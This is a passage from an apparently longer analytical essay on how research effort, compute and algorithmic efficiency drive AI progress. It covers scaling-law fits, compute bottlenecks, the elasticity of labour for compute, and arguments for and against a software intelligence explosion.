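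Estimates of r also depend on how broadly we define the field. Erdil and colleagues note that, in a new field, a narrow count of researchers often grows far faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller number. For chess, we could count only the people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on any game-playing program. The narrow count would usually give a lower r.

The Stockfish data provide modest evidence that more research leads to faster progress. The data on US productivity, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues also studied, do not show this. Research and productivity both rose so steadily that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect at all. This weakens the statistical case that ideas are getting harder to find, although it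 would be strange if research made no difference. The other four fields in the table have too little data to test whether more research speeds up progress.

Even a clear connection between research effort and progress could be misleading, because people may move into a field when it looks promising. Progress would then attract researchers as well as result from their work. Erdil and colleagues say this could bias their results in either direction.

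### What if progress was not constant?

A single average rate for a whole period hides any change within it. For computer vision, an r of 1.4 is too high for today if most of the gains came early and the field has since become harder, and too low if progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes the future rate as unclear, partly because it depends on how fast investment grows.

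The table is too optimistic about algorithms in general, because researchers tend to measure efficiency in fields that have progressed. About half of the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's study barely improved. This bias matters less for machine learning, which has clearly improved, but it is a reason not to expect the same returns from whatever AI researchers work on next.

The chess estimate of r = 0.8 may be too low because it counts every 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. The Houdini results showed that strong programs gain fewer points than weak ones from each doubling of compute. If a doubling is worth fewer than 99 points at Stockfish's level, Stockfish's efficiency has improved more than estimated, and r is higher than 0.8.

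For language models, the rate of progress may be the biggest uncertainty. Ho notes that earlier estimates of r used the threefold yearly gain from the 2024 paper. Threefold growth is about 1.6 doublings a year and tenfold is about 3.3, so r roughly doubles if tenfold is right and research effort is unchanged. But progress may have sped up only recently, in which case the higher rate should not be compared with research effort from earlier years.

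### What happens to r when compute is included?

Researchers also had much more compute for experiments each year, which a count of authors doesn't measure. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are hard to explore until computers get faster. This could explain why Grace found similar gains from algorithms and hardware. It would also mean that some of the improvement in algorithms is due to better computers.

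Leaving out compute makes r too high, possibly by enough to change the conclusion. In computer vision, efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year and the number of authors about 0.92 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about two doublings. The table shows how r changes with the share of research effort assigned to compute, if compute for vision experiments grew at that same rate.

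| Share of effort from compute | Doublings of research effort per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| A quarter | 1.20 | 1.1 |
| Half | 1.48 | 0.9 |

Nobody has measured this share well for the years in question, so we can't tell which side of the threshold r was on. Growing training runs cause a similar error. If some algorithms save more compute in larger runs, part of the measured progress came from building bigger models, and research gets too much credit. Ho sees this as a good reason to think existing estimates of r are far too high.

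### Training a model and running it

Nearly all of these estimates measure the compute needed to train a model, but the feedback loop also depends on the compute needed to run it. Ho points out that the two kinds of efficiency are separate. A company that learns to train the same model with half the compute can't run any more copies of it, unless the new method also makes the model smaller or faster.

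The company could instead use the savings to train a better model. Andy Jones found a rate at which training compute can be traded for playing compute in Hex. At that rate, each doubling of training efficiency would be equivalent to about 1.2 doublings in the number of AI researchers, and an r based on training would be about 15% too low. But if better training mostly leads to larger models that cost more to run and are only a little better at research, that r would be too high.

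## What has more compute bought in language models?

The effect of compute is easier to isolate than the effect of better algorithms, because researchers can train many models by the same method and vary only their size and the amount of text they learn from. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with more than 400 language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they fitted this formula to the results:

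L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model always gave the correct token a probability of one in seven, L would be the natural logarithm of 7, or about 1.95. N is the model's size in parameters (adjustable values), and D is the amount of training text in tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because text isn't perfectly predictable.

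The other two terms are the avoidable error. A / N^α is the part due to the model being too small, and B / D^β is the part due to too little text. A and B set the size of each part, while α (alpha) and β (beta) set how quickly it shrinks. (A and β have other meanings in Jones's equation.)

### What ten times more compute buys

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the scaling exponents α and β are roughly equal, so the best use of extra compute is to increase N and D at about the same rate. With ten times as much compute, that means training a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text.

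The original numbers in the formula were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding one exponent had made the fit worse. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a graph and estimated that E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

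The table applies these values to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and to three hypothetical successors. The last column gives the error as a number of equally likely tokens to choose from.

| Training compute | Prediction error | Avoidable error | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.974 | 0.157 | 7.2 |
| 10 times as much | 1.921 | 0.104 | 6.8 |
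| 100 times as much | 1.886 | 0.069 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.863 | 0.046 | 6.4 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the prediction error by less than 3%, and each further tenfold increase lowers it by less than the one before. The returns to compute, measured by prediction error, therefore diminish in both senses, for equal additions of compute and for each doubling. But every tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining avoidable error, so halving that error takes about 50 times as much compute.

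These gains also depend on having enough text. The last model in the table would need about 44 trillion tokens. If a company kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and only made the model larger, the avoidable error could never fall below 0.075.

The later rows are less reliable than the first. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further a model's compute exceeded that of the models used to fit it. The minimum error, E, is also uncertain. With the formula's original numbers, including 1.69 for E, Chinchilla's avoidable error would be 0.23 instead of 0.16.

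*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. That ratio leaves out the cost of running the model, and the paper notes that many developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheap to run.

### Why small gains in accuracy can matter

A 3% lower prediction error sounds trivial, but small improvements can make a large difference on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made up of many steps. Suppose the model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with overall success rate *s* is

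H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 69-step task half the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% halves its error rate, which doubles the length of task it can complete half the time to 138 steps. For a weaker model, the same half-point gain, from 90% to 90.5%, only extends that length from 6.6 steps to 6.9.

Task length can therefore grow steadily while gains in per-step accuracy shrink. Doubling the length three times requires raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to about 99.88%. On a test of single steps, the model would seem to have almost stopped improving.

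The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, completed 15 steps without a mistake less than half the time. If its success rate were constant, that would mean about 95% accuracy per step, far below its accuracy on the first step.

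Part of the reason is that the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers to contain more errors, the models did worse on step 100. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because a model may notice and correct a mistake. And the steps of a real project differ in difficulty. If one step needs an ability the model lacks, making it more reliable at the other steps will not help. The result shows that small gains in accuracy can be valuable, but we still have to measure how much they improve performance on actual work.

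### How capability scores rise with compute

Benchmark scores also level off near 100%, even if ability keeps improving. In the statistical model that Ho and colleagues use to combine benchmarks, three equal gains in ability could raise a score from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by adding harder tests as models master easier ones.

Cunningham and colleagues compared ECI scores with training compute across many models. They found an elasticity of about 6.5 when capability is measured as the exponential of the ECI score, so 1% more compute adds about 0.065 points to the score. Multiplying 6.5 by the natural logarithm of 10 gives the 15 points per tenfold increase in compute mentioned in the introduction.

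This estimate may be too high. Newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so comparing across models can attribute algorithmic gains to compute. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models within each of three Llama families. On average, ability rose by 0.39 units on their scale for every tenfold increase in compute. Judging by the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on both scales, one unit equals about 24 ECI points, so the average gain is about 9 points, with a range of 7 to 11 across the three families.

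The next table shows the yearly gain that each slope predicts if training compute grows fivefold a year.

| ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute | If algorithmic efficiency triples each year | If it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18 points a year | 25 points a year |
| 9 | 11 points a year | 15 points a year |

The highest score has risen by 14 to 16 points a year. A slope of 9 with tenfold algorithmic progress fits this well, and a slope of 15 with threefold progress comes fairly close. A slope of 15 with tenfold progress also fits if training compute has hardly grown. We can't tell from the trend alone which is right, because a lower estimate for compute always gives a higher one for algorithms.

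Fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds about 10 points a year if the slope is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and about 6 if it is 9. If training runs stopped growing, the yearly gain would fall by that amount, and by more if algorithms then improved more slowly too.

### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI and other companies were getting smaller gains from larger models than they had hoped. Many people asked whether scaling had hit a "wall". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall.

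The scores in Ho and colleagues' paper help explain the disagreement. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025 as its largest model, scored 2.09 on their scale, well above GPT-4o's 1.77. The gap is equivalent to about 8 ECI points. But o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI had released five months earlier, scored 2.16, and the full o1 scored 2.28. A larger model was still better than its predecessors, but training models to reason had brought bigger gains.

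A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Ho and colleagues chose that date to make the forecast look as bad as possible. Every later model that set a new record was a reasoning model. The people who expected AI as a whole to stall were therefore wrong. They may still have been right that pretraining alone was bringing smaller gains than before, because its effect is hard to separate from that of the new methods.

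### Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning cost more?

Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the models learn to write out long chains of reasoning. Companies can then use more compute for further training of this kind or for inference, which is running the trained model.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results for its own reasoning models to compare the gains from reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. Matching the improvement from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord argues that companies could make such large increases only because they started from a very low base.

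Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning to 10 units raises total training compute by only 9%. Going from 10 to 100 units nearly doubles the total, from 110 to 200. The next tenfold increase brings it to 1,100, 5.5 times as much. Once the compute used for reinforcement learning is no longer small compared with pretraining, most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

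Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord's educated guess is that an equal gain would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Ord gets the estimate of a million by squaring his estimate for inference, so it is very sensitive to that number. In Andy Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times as much training compute was worth about 15 times as much playing compute, so 100 times as much training would be worth about 225 times as much playing. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000, which is still an extremely large increase in compute, but 20 times smaller than a million.

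Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* partly agrees with this argument. If a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, longer reasoning often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do tasks it could not do before, however long it reasoned. The reply adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that companies have probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

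Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering also falls quickly. But it also found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

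Suppose the next level of ability takes ten times as much inference compute, and the cost of each level falls tenfold a year. In a year, the next level would cost what the current one costs today. A company could move up one level a year without raising its cost per task, although anyone who wanted a level sooner would have to pay much more. If costs fell only threefold a year, the company would have to wait about two years for each level. Ord's ratios measure how much compute a gain takes with fixed methods, so they do not show how fast better methods will reduce the cost.

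In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out that models also use more compute because they now do larger tasks. A model needs more compute to write a whole program than a single function, just as a programmer needs more time. Redwood thinks that most recent progress probably did not come from an unsustainable increase in reasoning. To check this, we would need to compare the compute that old and new models use on tasks of the same size.

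### How long can the inputs keep growing?

Companies may not be able to keep buying tenfold increases in compute, even if each one remains worth the price. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, the current rate of about $40 billion a year would reach about $2.6 trillion after three years.

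Revenue could pay for some of this spending, and investors have paid for much of it so far. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that research spending might eventually grow faster than the economy can support.

The supply of chips is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while training compute has grown fourfold to fivefold a year. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a while by using a larger share of it, but that share cannot keep rising forever, and the same chips are needed to serve customers.

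Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a compute shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for AI agents that work with long documents and records. The best models would become more expensive to use, and ordinary users would switch to smaller ones. Efficiency gains would soften the effect, because small models would soon match today's best. The shortage could therefore slow the spread of the most capable AI without making the AI that most people use any worse.

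Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier AI agents at once. A shortage would mean demand had grown even faster than this supply.

Data centres also need electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, companies cancelled projects worth $85 billion. These cancellations are too few to stop compute from growing, but opposition may increase as data centres get larger.

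In a 2026 discussion of his essays on compute, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. This fits his view that reinforcement learning gave companies a large but temporary opportunity to improve models cheaply. His argument assumes that companies will not find another method that starts from a similarly low base. In late 2024, people who expected a stall did not foresee how much reasoning models would add.

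### What a slowdown in compute would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete. They expect compute growth to slow partly because of an Epoch AI argument about lead times. If larger data centres take longer to build, companies have to commit money earlier, before they know how much their next models will earn.

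Their model starts from two assumptions. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with compute for experiments as the only research input. Once growth is steady, this gives

growth rate of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here *k* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and *r* is the returns to research effort. Compute affects the time horizon in two ways, because companies use it to train models and to discover better algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, and a doubling that took seven months takes 14.

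Whitfill and colleagues estimate *k* at about 0.45 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Ho and colleagues' data, converted from ability to time horizons with their formula, imply about 4.2 times. Both figures come from only a few model families, so the difference is not surprising.

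Whitfill and colleagues based their estimate of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. The time horizon at a 50% success rate would then reach one month in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at its old rate. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because the 80% time horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

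The delays could be even longer. In both model families, the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models. Some of this leveling off disappeared when Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for Llama's training, which used the same text for models of every size. If they include the rest in their forecast, a one-week time horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

The model fits the events of 2024 less well. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time for time horizons may have fallen from seven months to four that year. If time horizons always grow in proportion to compute, compute growth should have sped up by a similar amount. Yet Ho later described a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Compute for experiments may have grown faster, or reasoning models may have produced a gain that the assumption of proportional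 growth doesn't account for.

Most importantly, the model assumes only compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers. In that version, halving compute growth while keeping staff growth unchanged reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But neither version includes AI systems that do research, whose numbers could grow much faster than any human workforce. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast would no longer apply if such systems could speed up progress without more compute.

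## Would a fixed supply of compute stop software progress?

If a company stopped buying chips, better algorithms would still let it run more AI researchers on the chips it had. How much they achieved would depend on how well they could do research without more compute for experiments.

Research on algorithms needs experiments because nobody can reliably predict from a method's description how well it will work. Researchers have to train one model with the method and one without it, then compare them. A fair comparison takes many runs, since bad settings can make a good method look useless. When Gundlach and colleagues measured how much individual inventions improved language models, they had to choose a learning rate for each design. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each step of training. They tried 8 values at each of 11 model sizes, or 88 short runs per design, before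 the main experiments began.

AI companies do this on a huge scale. Epoch AI estimates, as noted in the introduction, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of language models. A company with that split could not make up for a shortage by cancelling its final training runs, because that would give it only about 11% more compute for experiments.

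The 90% figure shows how companies divide their compute when skilled researchers are scarce and expensive. If companies had millions of AI researchers, they might put more thought into each experiment and run fewer of them.

### How well can labour replace compute?

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a *constant-elasticity production function*:

research effort = (γ × K^p + (1 − γ) × L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

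K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, and AI then increases labour to 1,000 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 2, p is 0.5 and research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266. If σ is 0.5, p is −1 and effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), which is just under 2.

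| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times as much labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 32 | None |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to self-improving AI on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for compute, and growth becomes explosive if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2, because 1% more labour adds only 0.5% to research effort. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so the acceleration cannot last unless ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, since a fixed team of humans could then produce explosive growth too.

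However, the ceiling may be far off. With σ at 0.9, a thousandfold rise in labour still makes research effort 17 times as large, and the ceiling is 30 times higher than that. An elasticity slightly below 1 would allow a long period of fast progress before compute became the main constraint, while an elasticity of 0.5 would allow almost none.

### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used for training.

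Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The first version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58, which means that companies use about six times as much compute per employee each time wages double relative to the price of compute. In the example above, a thousandfold rise in labour would increase research effort about 330-fold.

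The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models. These experiments became more expensive because the best models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If compute halves in price but the best model needs five times as much, a full-size experiment costs 2.5 times as much. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily replace these experiments with labour. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

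There is some reason to doubt the first version. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the first estimate is above it.

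The second version has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of full-size experiments a company can run is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant. This number therefore never changes in their data, which makes it hard to learn how companies replace full-size experiments when they can run fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

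The assumption also fits badly with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The sources may differ partly because they count different things as training. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would do little harm, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both estimates.

Even perfect data from these years would cover only companies with human researchers, whose numbers grew far less than a thousandfold. The study is most useful for showing that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the best models.

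### Algorithms that need large training runs

Compute could also limit software progress because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for the largest language models. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the doublings in this gain.

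The bigger change was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At the scale of the largest models in 2023, this switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 352. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended that developers with ten times as much compute train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla researchers found that both should grow at about the same rate, which reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. All the other changes together reduced it by a factor of only 2.6.

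The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because its avoidable error falls faster as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues found that this error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern transformers. These exponents imply that the transformer's advantage, measured as how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same avoidable error, nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

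A company that switched to transformers and then only built larger models would therefore seem to have better algorithms every year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the efficiency of a series of models, relative to LSTMs, grows by 63% a year. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

This could make estimates of r much too high for a world with fixed compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in about a decade for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations. That is 4.3 doublings, compared with 11.7 for the largest models. If the same research effort produced both improvements, r is 2.7 times lower at the small scale.

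These numbers are rough. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the results to training runs about 100,000 times as large. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% changes the estimated total gain from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. Researchers have also spent much more time tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so the true gap may be smaller. But in all of these checks, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress.

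A company that stopped buying chips today would also have far more than 10¹⁶ operations to work with. If its researchers found a successor to the transformer, they would immediately get its full benefit at their current scale. They would miss only the extra benefit of larger training runs. Dependence on scale is therefore a reason to expect slower progress with fixed compute, but not to expect none.

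### What if better algorithms are useless without more compute?

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which progress does stop. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, or A × T. In the extreme case, it is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but any further improvement adds nothing, even if A reaches a million. If the company then doubles its compute to 200, capability jumps to 40,000, because some of the unused improvements start to help.

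The two formulas give the same results as long as T is larger than A. A long record of progress in the largest models could therefore fit both, and their results for those models would differ only if compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving. The difference would show up sooner in small training runs, because in the extreme case better algorithms would already have stopped helping them. Gundlach and colleagues found that small runs gained much less than large ones but still gained, so the extreme case is too pessimistic as a description of the past.

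Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods for large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Researchers had little reason to perfect methods for model sizes that would soon be out of date, or to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had, since nobody could have tested them. If compute stopped growing permanently, they would have a reason to look for ways to get more out of training runs of the same size, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift in research *directed technical change*.

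This is plausible, and if it is true, researchers could do more with fixed compute than the past record suggests. But university laboratories work with much less compute than the leading companies, and the largest training runs kept growing throughout the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. We don't know how quickly researchers would find such methods, or how many exist.

### Could AI researchers work around the limit?

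Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI researchers might not need more chips. Their first reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

If efficiency doubles for both training and running models, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and progress again accelerates if r is above 1.

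However, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs only if researchers keep testing models of the same ability. If they have to test models close to the best available, they can't run more experiments, because companies use the efficiency gains to make the best models better. Whitfill and Wu assume this in the second version of their analysis. The reply therefore works if researchers can still learn how to improve this year's models from experiments on last year's. That is probably true for some improvements, such as faster ways to do the same calculations, and less likely for abilities that only the best models have.

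Researchers could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If researchers could always do this, they could run 1,000 small experiments with the compute needed for one large one. But this is a one-off gain. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

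Predicting how one method will perform at a larger scale may also be easier than choosing between methods. Suppose a new method is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a small training run, and that ratio doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In a run 1,000 times as large, the new method would be almost nine times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only at one small size might discard it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some valuable methods could even make small models worse.

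Testing at several small sizes would help, because it shows whether the advantage is growing. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, needed only three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia released in 2017, to find that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But the total gain they calculated for large models could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Small experiments can probably identify many of the promising methods, though researchers would still need some large ones to learn which are worth using.

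Eth and Davidson also expect a large AI workforce to get more out of each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, choosing more carefully what to test and stopping a run once the result is clear. These savings are limited. If half of all experiments are wasted, eliminating the waste at most doubles the number of useful ones. AI researchers could also work on prompts and scaffolds, which need little compute to test, but it is unclear how much improvement this would bring before they need a better underlying model.

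### Would training take too long?

Even with enough compute for experiments, each new generation of AI takes time to train. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If every generation trained three times faster than the last, a two-month run would shrink to about two days after three generations.

But in Eth and Davidson's example of a 30-fold gain, making training three times faster uses up about a third of the gain, measured in doublings. If only the other two-thirds makes the AI workforce more productive, r has to be above about 1.5 for progress to accelerate. They accept that companies may not be able to keep shortening their training runs and still improve their models fast enough. They suggest that AI researchers could instead fine-tune existing models or modify parts of them, but they do not estimate how much this could improve the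 models.

### How much lower is r with fixed compute?

Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4 when compute is growing, and between 0.5 and 2 when it is fixed. They use a lower range for fixed compute because working around a shortage would slow research down, and because each increase in compute may have created new easy discoveries, which would stop appearing if compute stopped growing.

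The new range is a judgement, not a calculation. Halving r would be right if σ were exactly 1 and labour and compute had equal weight. If σ is close to zero and the compute needed per experiment does not fall, halving r is far too small a correction. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, r needs no correction for the shortage of experiments.

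Even at the bottom of the range, progress would slow rather than stop immediately. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last. Starting from the one-month doubling in Eth and Davidson's earlier example, efficiency would rise 16-fold in 15 months, and the next doubling would take 16 months.

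## Why do authors draw opposite conclusions from the same record?

Eth and Davidson's range for r on a fixed stock of chips runs from 0.5 to 2, which is consistent with both a slowdown and an acceleration. Most of the other estimates are just as inconclusive, so anyone confident about the outcome must be relying on something else, usually a belief about which part of the past AI research will resemble. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists argued about this long before AI did any research, and they mostly cited the same facts about chess, chips, science and economic growth.

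### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is 0.5, then 100 neutrons produce 50 more, then 25, and the total never passes 200. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons in each round grows until something stops it. For AI, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

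Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- **k below 1.** Self-improvement fizzles out because returns are logarithmic, as in the example from the introduction. Faster chips achieve so little that chipmakers stop building new factories for them.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI gradually does more of the world's research, and economic growth speeds up slowly enough for people to react.
- **k far above 1.** An AI improves itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind.

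The speed also depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects some AI improvements to feed back quickly, as the immediate neutrons do, because an AI could rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

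Yudkowsky does not try to estimate k for AI and says the reactor is only an illustration. The case for a high k rests mainly on evidence from human evolution.

### Did evolution find intelligence harder to improve?

Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of the human brain. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky uses 3.2 million years for the earlier step and 1.8 million for the later one.

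These species are arbitrary markers, so brains may have improved less in the second interval. Yudkowsky replies that brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising rate, and that the evidence from tools and campfires looks similar.

Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger as our ancestors came to compete more with their brains. Stronger selection could then hide the rising difficulty of improving the brain, just as a growing research team can hide rising difficulty in research. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably increased, but argues that this can't hide a steep fall in the value of each improvement. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of N, which takes about 2 ln(N)/*s* generations. In a population of 100,000, a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 770 generations,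 while a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes about 7,700. If improvements to the brain had become much less valuable, its evolution would have nearly stopped. The main exception is if slightly cleverer individuals had far more children for some other reason, such as everyone preferring the cleverest mates.

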